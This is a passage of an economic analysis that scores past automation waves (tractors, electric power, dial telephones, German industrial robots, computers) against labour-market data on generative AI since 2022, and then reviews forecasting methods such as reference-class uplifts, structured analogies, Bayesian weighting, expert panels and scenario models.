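The American decline also began too early for most firms to have reorganized around chatbots. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that hiring of early-career workers dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. The drop may instead reflect employers' expectations of AI or the end of the technology hiring boom. The paper estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025.

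Switchboards get half a point on each of these two questions. Dial exchanges closed a common first job to young women, most of whom seem to have found other work, and that fits what has happened to young people in exposed occupations so far. But existing operators were a third less likely to be doing the job ten years later, and those over 25 suffered most. Nothing comparable has happened to experienced employees since 2022.

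It has happened to experienced freelance writers and translators, and the switchboard record predicted that better than the German one. But most workers are employees, so the table gives more weight to the payroll data.

The spread of tractors did not predict how generative AI's early effects on jobs would differ by age. In Eisner's comparison of counties, older farm workers lost employment where tractors spread, while boys who grew up there did comparatively well.

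### Educated work and routine work

Forecasters learned from computerization that machines take over routine tasks and make people who solve problems more valuable. Exposure scores for generative AI contradict the second half of that lesson, because programmers, writers and analysts rank near the top. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports that studies of Latin America also find the highest exposure in educated office work.

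Job losses have followed the pattern set by computers more closely than exposure to AI has. Most of the decline that Dominski and colleagues found among workers under 30 came from office support and customer service, and it was concentrated among people without a college degree. Technical occupations, where AI's abilities advanced most, contributed little. A forecaster who expected clerical work to keep shrinking would have been right about the largest losses so far but wrong about which jobs AI could do, so computers get half a point.

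Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) observe that many office careers begin with tasks that are routine but mentally demanding, such as debugging code or reviewing legal documents. If these tasks count as routine, the computer era would also have predicted the losses among beginners, but counting them widens the definition in hindsight, after seeing which jobs shrank. In the computer era, "routine" meant work that a programmer could reduce to rules, and nobody could have written the rules for reviewing a contract.

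Switchboards also get half a point here. Operators resemble today's customer service workers, but the history of one occupation gives no guidance about programmers or lawyers. Robots are a poor match because they displaced factory machine operators, and generative AI has had little effect in factories. The best-placed workers gained from electricity, as they have from AI, but electricity replaced craftsmen with less skilled workers, whereas AI seems to have reduced entry for the less educated.

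German factories and telephone exchanges both match the payroll data on jobs and wages, because they cut jobs without clearly reducing local pay. Farmhands also lost jobs, but the wage records are too sparse to give that episode a full point. Electricity doesn't match because cotton mills kept their headcount and raised pay for their highest-paid workers.

### The ranking

Robots in Germany come first with 5 points and switchboards second with 4.5. Computers, electric power and farm machinery have 2.5 each, and they rank in that order because computers have no misses, electric power has one and farm machinery has two.

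Computers score low because of gaps in the records. The early computer data cover only three of the questions, and on those computers score 2.5 out of 3, the same rate as robots on six questions. Every episode is right on two of those three, so only the third helps compare computers with the other episodes.

A different method also puts AI close to computers. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) adds up the effects of automation on demand through profits, wages in general and the pay of exposed workers. A positive total means automation supports demand. Electrification scores 0.076, computers score zero and generative AI scores −0.004, which is too near zero for its sign to mean much. The study treats the results for older episodes as a rough check on direction, and the expected results it compares them with came from historians who already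 knew the outcomes.

### Testing the ranking

The next table repeats the scoring with one choice changed at a time. Leaving out either the speed of change or total employment lowers every score by one and does not change the ranking.

| Change | Farm machinery | Electric power | Switchboards | Robots (Germany) | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Leave out hiring or dismissals | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
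| Leave out age groups | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Leave out both of these | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Leave out skill and pay | 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Leave out jobs or wages | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Judge age by freelancers | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Trust Danish data | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

Switchboards and robots score higher than the other episodes no matter which question is dropped. Their order depends on the hiring and age questions. These overlap because when a firm stops hiring, its youngest group of workers shrinks first, so including both questions counts the same event twice. With both questions dropped, switchboards rank first.

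*Changing the country.* If the American study replaces the German one, robots' score falls from 5 to 1.5 and they lose their place entirely, because robots lowered total employment and wages in American localities and the study can't separate new workers from existing ones. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) finds that robots partly explain why American workers have become less likely to move into better-paid occupations since 2000, whereas Danish chatbot users have made such moves more often than non-users. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites research by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito in which cheaper robots raised employment, and warns against applying such estimates from one country to another. Robots had three different effects on jobs across these studies, so the German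 result reflects employers and customers as much as robots.

Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates imply that employers' use of chatbots can explain less than a quarter of the decline in early-career jobs in Denmark. The early-career share of employment, about 8 percent, fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the data rule out a fall of more than a third of a point at those workplaces. Adoption can therefore explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, of the decline.

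If that reading is right, AI has not yet caused any job losses, so the episodes cannot be scored on how losses split between hiring and dismissals, age groups or skill levels. Neither jobs nor pay changed measurably for AI users. Farm machinery and switchboards are then wrong about both jobs and wages, and robots and electricity are half right.

The spread of computers matches the Danish data on pay. In the 1980s, workers who used computers earned more than others, and the economist Alan Krueger thought computers were the reason. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later found a similar premium for people who used pencils at work, which suggested that better-paid workers were more likely to get such tools. Danish chatbot users also earn more, by about 9 percent where the employer encourages use and 4 percent where it doesn't, but the whole difference predates chatbots. Computers score highest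 on the Danish evidence, with 3 points.

Whether a narrow or a broad comparison works better therefore also depends on the choice between Danish and American data. Single machines that took over particular tasks are a better match for the American payroll data, while technologies that spread everywhere are a better match for the Danish registers. The Danish study has the stronger design but stops in 2024, and the American losses grew afterwards. Dominski and colleagues estimate a decline among young workers of 3 to 5 percent for three-year periods ending in 2025 and about 8 percent for those ending in 2026. The Danish comparison could also miss employers who stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, although Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on non-adopters are probably small.

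Counting from GPT-2's release in 2019 makes generative AI nearly eight years old instead of four. The job losses among young people remain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find them when they measure from 2018 and 2019. The marks in the table stay the same, but eight years without a fall in total employment is stronger evidence of slow change than four.

Even with the earlier date, the robots column has a more serious problem, because its data cover a late stage and show clear losses only after 2007. Data from when robots were as old as AI is now, counted either way, might have shown no effect. Treating robots as "no record" on hiring, age and wages would cut their score to 2. This problem affects switchboards less, because young women's operator jobs disappeared as soon as a city switched. Switchboards are therefore the safer choice for the American data, even though robots score half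 a point higher.

### Why a slow effect and no effect look alike

The row for total employment gives every episode a match, but the match may be empty. Esposito and Zhang built a model of the whole economy to work out how large a fall in paid hours should be visible. AI's computing efficiency rises by 50 percent, and the effort needed to start a new project falls by 25 percent. Paid hours are

hours = (hours per unit × units produced) + hours spent maintaining products + hours spent developing new ones

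Better AI lowers the hours per unit immediately. Output takes longer to rise, because a firm has to find more customers and build up distribution. In the model, an existing product closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its current sales q and its best level of sales q* each year:

yearly change in q = λ × (q* − q)

The standard case sets λ at 0.2, so that half of a fixed gap closes in about three and a half years.

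If the whole efficiency gain arrives on one day, automation saves 4.75 percent of paid hours. Extra hiring to develop new products adds back 0.17 points, so hours fall by 4.58 percent. Real wages drop by 9 percent at first, which makes expansion cheaper, and hours recover after about three years. If firms could sell more immediately, hours would fall by only 0.07 percent. Nearly all of the loss comes from the delay between needing fewer hours per unit and selling more units.

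Spreading the gain over seven years gives output time to catch up with each improvement. Hours then fall by at most 0.23 percent, or 23 hours in every 10,000, a little under four years after the start, and recover about three years later. The size of the dip depends on how fast AI's gains arrive and how fast firms expand:

| How quickly existing products expand | All at once | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 7 years | Over 10 years |
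|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.46% | 1.91% | 0.91% | 0.59% | 0.26% |
| Half the gap in 3.5 years | 4.58% | 1.09% | 0.40% | 0.23% | 0.07% |
| Half the gap in 1 year | 4.61% | 0.50% | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Immediately | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Esposito and Zhang judge that a dip of more than 2 percent would appear in payroll data as a decline, and a dip of between 1 and 2 percent as a stall in job growth. They consider anything below about half a percent too small to detect. American payrolls show neither a decline nor a stall, which rules out a sudden gain from AI unless firms can expand immediately, and makes a gain spread over two years unlikely unless they expand quickly. The payroll data cannot distinguish a gain spread over seven years from AI having no effect on employment.

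The 50 percent gain is an assumption, and a larger gain would deepen the dip. The gradual case is also more favorable to workers than it sounds, because only the labor saving is gradual. New projects become easier to start on the first day, so hiring for them initially outpaces the losses. The model has one representative household and does not distinguish young workers from old, so it cannot predict that newcomers would lose out first.

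Where the economy now stands on the seven-year path depends on the starting date. If the path starts with GPT-2, the dip was deepest around the end of 2022 and closed around the end of 2025. If it starts with ChatGPT, the dip was deepest in about September 2026 and will close in late 2029. Today's payroll totals are consistent with either starting date, so they don't show whether the worst is over or happening now.

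### The cells that stay undecided

The five matches on total employment are inconclusive, because steady employment is consistent with either a slow effect or no effect. The questions about hiring and age could distinguish between the two, but the Danish results, the abrupt break in late 2022 and the Norwegian estimate make it unclear how much of the decline among beginners AI caused.

No episode can be scored on new work yet, because the first signs resemble several of them. German factories created new tasks in the same plants, and Danish workers report similar ones. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, about 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involve checking AI's output or its compliance with rules, and 26 percent involve fitting AI into existing work. Computers brought new firms, and studies of start-ups since ChatGPT suggest a similar increase. Esposito and Zhang note that the number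 of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. Most such businesses are part-time, and nobody has shown that AI caused the growth.

Official statistics will also record new work late. If hours in new activities reach payroll data one to three years after people work them, the 0.23 percent dip in the seven-year case would appear as a dip of 0.6 to 1 percent, and the recovery would seem to take up to five years longer. The history of computers suggests a similar timetable, since by one estimate most of the new job titles they brought came after 1990. On either timeline, AI reaches the equivalent of 1990 in 2031 or 2032.

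## What the test implies for forecasting methods

The adoption of robots in Germany and of dial telephones fits the American data since 2022 better than the adoption of tractors, electric motors or computers does. A forecaster who copied only the best-fitting episode would rely on one case out of five. It is safer to use all five, give more weight to those that predicted well, and compare the result with forecasts made by other methods.

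### How planners use past projects

Kahneman and Tversky advised forecasters to ask how similar cases turned out before asking what is special about a new one. In 2004 the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg helped the UK Department for Transport turn that advice into a routine for planners, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains the steps. Planners pick a class of finished projects that resemble the new one and work out how far each ran over its budget. They then raise the new budget by a percentage, called an uplift, that depends on how much risk of an overrun they will accept.

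The class for roads contained 172 projects. Four fifths of them ran over by 32 percent or less, so a planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of an overrun budgets £132 million for a road estimated at £100 million. A planner who accepts an even chance adds only 15 percent. Rail projects overran more, and the corresponding increases are 57 and 40 percent.

In October 2004, the engineering firm Ove Arup used the uplifts to review a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. Based on the rail uplifts, the project needed a budget of £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Arup concluded that the promoters were too optimistic, even though the promoters had compared their costs with those of other British light rail schemes.

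Planners may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did. It is sensible to apply the same rule to AI, so anyone who expects it to change work faster than earlier technologies did should be able to show a difference. Workers took up chatbots faster than they took up computers, which is some evidence of a difference, but the mix of occupations has changed only slightly faster.

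Flyvbjerg adds that the method helps little when forecasters benefit from a biased forecast, as cities do when they compete for rail funds. Some prominent forecasts about AI come from companies that sell it, which is another reason to prefer methods whose inputs anyone can check.

### Five cases instead of 172

The worst tenth of 172 road projects is 17, enough to estimate how bad a bad outcome will be. Five waves of automation are too few to make that estimate.

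None of the five waves lowered total employment in the records used here, if German data stand for robots, but five cases are weak evidence that new technologies rarely do so. If each new technology had a 45 percent chance of lowering employment, five in a row would still leave it unharmed about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, five good outcomes are therefore compatible with any chance of harm up to 45 percent. After 172 good outcomes, the limit would be under 2 percent. The evidence is weaker still because tractors and electric motors spread during overlapping periods, and the American study of robots found a fall in employment.

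Forecasters also face what philosophers call the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and different classes give different answers. A forecaster asked in 2022 whether AI would hurt experienced workers more than newcomers would have had a usable record from three of the five episodes. Tractors and dial telephones hurt experienced workers more, while robots in Germany mostly kept newcomers out, so the chance would have seemed to be two in three. If the forecaster had counted only machines that arrived gradually at large employers, only the German case would have remained and the answer would have reversed. The narrower class looks right today because American payrolls have followed the German pattern, but choosing it in 2022 would have been a guess based on one country.

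### Structured analogies

People often forecast from analogies without a fixed method. Green and Armstrong (2007) proposed one in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Each expert lists past cases, rates how similar each is to the new one, and matches each past outcome with a possible outcome of the new case. An administrator, not the expert, then derives the forecast.

Suppose an expert on office work lists three cases, with invented similarity ratings out of ten:

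| Past case | Similarity | Matching outcome for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machines in banks | 7 | Jobs hold up for decades |
| Dial telephones | 5 | Experienced staff lose their jobs |
| Robots in German factories | 4 | Newcomers find fewer openings |

An administrator who relies on the closest case will forecast that jobs hold up. One who sets probabilities in proportion to the 16 points will give that outcome a 44 percent chance and the other two 31 and 25 percent.

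Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight conflicts in which experts had to predict the decisions people had made. Experts without the method were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. With it, 46 percent of forecasts were right, rising to 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not improve accuracy.

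The 60 percent may partly reflect forecasters who knew more to begin with. Forecasters of AI can also rarely meet the condition, since nobody now working remembers the electrification of factories, and only computers and robots are recent enough to recall firsthand. Eight conflicts also give little evidence that the method works on a different kind of question, such as how technology affects an economy.

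The choice of analogies can introduce bias as well. Green and Armstrong later used analogies to assess public alarm about global warming. A forecasting instructor quoted by Gelman (2013) objected that they treated Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* only as the cause of an excessive ban on the pesticide DDT and ignored its wider influence. Accounts of past technologies can be selective in the same way. For example, the history of bank tellers is reassuring if the account stops in 2010 but worrying if it continues to 2025.

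### Weighting episodes by how well they predicted

Once results arrive, a forecaster can adjust the weights using Bayes' rule. The forecaster multiplies each episode's weight by the probability of the actual outcome under a forecast based on that episode, then divides by the total so that the weights add up to one.

Suppose three episodes, A, B and C, start with equal weights. They imply probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that young people will lose jobs to AI in exposed occupations within four years. If that happens, each episode's new weight is its probability divided by the sum of all three, 1.4, which gives 0.14, 0.36 and 0.50. Episode C then has three and a half times the weight of A, but A still contributes to the forecast.

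The next forecast uses these weights. If A, B and C imply probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 that experienced workers will lose jobs next, the combined forecast is 0.37 with equal weights and 0.28 with the new ones (0.14 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.4 + 0.50 × 0.1).

| What the forecaster does | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Learns that the event happened | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
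| Counts the same event twice | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Is only 75 percent sure that AI caused the losses | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The hiring figures and the age figures largely describe one event, so they are easy to double count. Scoring them separately raises C's weight to 0.63 without any new evidence.

Doubt about the cause has the opposite effect. If AI had not reduced young people's employment, the weights would have been 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, in favor of A. A forecaster who is 75 percent sure that it did averages the two sets of weights, counting this one for a quarter. The American payroll records and the Danish registers differ enough to justify such caution. Steady total employment barely affects the weights, because a forecast based on any of the episodes would have made it likely.

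Bayes' rule compares episodes only with one another. Had the probabilities been 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07, the weights would still be 0.14, 0.36 and 0.50, although all three episodes would have predicted badly. Adding a fourth entry, "unlike any of these", makes such a failure visible. If this entry started with the same weight as the others and always assigned a probability of 0.5, its weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.78, a strong sign that the forecaster should look beyond these three episodes.

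A forecaster should set the probabilities before the data arrive, because probabilities chosen now will tend to favor whichever past wave of automation already seems to fit.

### Exposure scores and official projections

Forecasters who distrust history often start from what machines can do. David Deming's newsletter, Forked Lightning, cites a McKinsey estimate that generative AI and other technologies could automate 30 percent of American work hours by 2030. The estimate rests on experts' judgments of when machines will match people at broad skills. Deming expects much slower change and notes that Frey and Osborne used a similar method for their 47 percent forecast. Eleven years after that forecast, the country had 22 million more jobs. Total employment is an unfair test of a claim about which jobs machines could do, but Deming adds that Frey and Osborne had retreated from the claim by 2019.

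Turning an exposure score into a job forecast requires assumptions about adoption, replacement and demand, and those assumptions largely determine the forecast.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation about ten years ahead, and some researchers use these projections to check exposure scores. Yin and Ogut discuss a finding by Massenkoff and McCrory that occupations with more observed use of Claude have slower projected growth, while the Eloundou ratings alone do not predict the projections. Projected growth was 0.70 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure, but only 0.38 points lower when Yin and Ogut adjusted the mix of Claude's users to match the workforce.

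Even the larger figure would not show that the score predicts jobs, because it compares one forecast with another. The Bureau's forecasts can also be far off, as they were for bank tellers.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes predictions collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. On average, economists gave a 47 percent chance to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI could complete coding tasks that take a person five days. They gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, in which AI would outperform everyone at many tasks and robots would do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people.

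The median economist on the panel expected the economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, about half a point more than most official forecasts. Even with rapid AI progress, the economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall only from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050, and they attributed roughly half of the long-run decline to AI. Some said they were cautious because electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The panel's forecast therefore rests partly on history, so its agreement with history is not independent confirmation.

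*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Past waves of automation offer evidence on the first question but hardly any on the second, so studying them addresses the larger disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute checks its panels' forecasts against results, unlike most people who argue from history. It convened 169 people in 2022, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Language models scored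 much higher on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than the forecasters had expected. The panels may be more accurate about jobs than about test scores, but nobody can check that yet.

Experts also change their choice of analogy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a separate panel that ranked AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of past technologies. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38 to 53 percent in nine months. Superforecasters' most common answer also moved to that level, from a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. The experts were reacting to AI, since the history of electricity had not changed.

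### Scenario models

Scenario models describe more than one possible outcome instead of choosing a single forecast. In an article for the IMF (2023), the economist Anton Korinek argued that governments should plan for several futures because leading experts disagree so sharply about AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios for the United States in 2030. It separates the 62 percent of workers in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) from the rest, whom AI affects only indirectly.

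| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that use in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
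| Size of the economy, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

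Multiplying the first two rows gives 4, 12 and 30 percent as the share of work that involves AI in the three scenarios. All three start from the same mid-2026 estimate of about 1.4 percent (0.14 × 0.10) and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so forecasters cannot use payroll data through 2026 to tell them apart. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities and write that "none of the three can be ruled out". In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing, although Anthropic's economists warn that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

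The panel's forecasts cannot simply fill in the missing probabilities, because its scenarios describe what AI can do, while those of Korinek and colleagues also assume how widely people use it. The panel's experts also expected growth of around 4 percent a year if AI progressed rapidly, only about a quarter of the rate in the extreme scenario.

The model's assumptions draw on history. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks appeared about as fast as old ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, but about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario uses the later rate and the other two assume something worse, so none assumes conditions as favorable as those from 1947 to 1987.

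The evidence since 2022 can also inform assumptions about how readily pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if pay is fully flexible, cognitive workers' pay falls 42 percent below its path without AI, and 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. If pay adjusts very slowly, it ends up 3 percent above that path, but 24 percent are unemployed. American base pay has hardly moved so far while young people's jobs have declined, which suggests that pay adjusts slowly, at least for small changes.

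The model treats all workers within each group alike, so it cannot produce a split between newcomers and experienced staff, the pattern that best distinguishes the historical episodes. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions but omits age for the same reason.

### A technology that changed during the test

The main objection to scoring episodes on four years of data is that AI changed during that time. In 2023 a worker typed a question into a chatbot and used the answer. By 2026 agents could carry out long tasks alone. If agents replace people where chatbots mostly helped them, the early data describe a different technology. Korinek and colleagues make the same distinction, setting the share of AI use that replaces a person's work at 50 percent for a case resembling chatbot use today and at 90 percent for a world in which agents are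 the norm.

Earlier technologies also improved while they spread. Forked Lightning points out that engineers needed 35 years after Michael Faraday's discovery to make the dynamo's current steady enough for industry. Early tractors could not cultivate corn or cotton. Continual improvement is part of the definition of a general-purpose technology, so a forecaster who consults such cases already allows for some improvement.

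This reply supports the use of history better than it supports the early data. Someone studying corn farms in 1921 would have seen little effect from tractors and might have concluded that they did not threaten corn growers. Someone studying bank tellers in 2005 would have made the same mistake. In both cases, a later version of the technology or a different technology did what the first could not.

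AI has also improved much faster. The Institute's panel forecasts the longest software task that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, the research group METR added a new Anthropic model that reached just over three hours.

If agents are more disruptive than chatbots, young workers' losses should have accelerated as agents spread. The evidence is mixed. In the ADP payroll records, the gap between exposed and other occupations widened more slowly after July 2025, by about 4.4 points a year compared with about 5.6 before. In the government household survey, however, Dominski and colleagues' estimate of young workers' losses was larger for periods ending in 2026 than for those ending in 2025.

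A forecaster who accepts part of the objection can still use the early data, for example at half strength. This means raising each episode's probability to the power of one half before applying Bayes' rule. In the invented example, the weights then become 0.22, 0.36 and 0.42 instead of 0.14, 0.36 and 0.50. The Danish registers should be discounted the most, because they cover little beyond the chatbot years.
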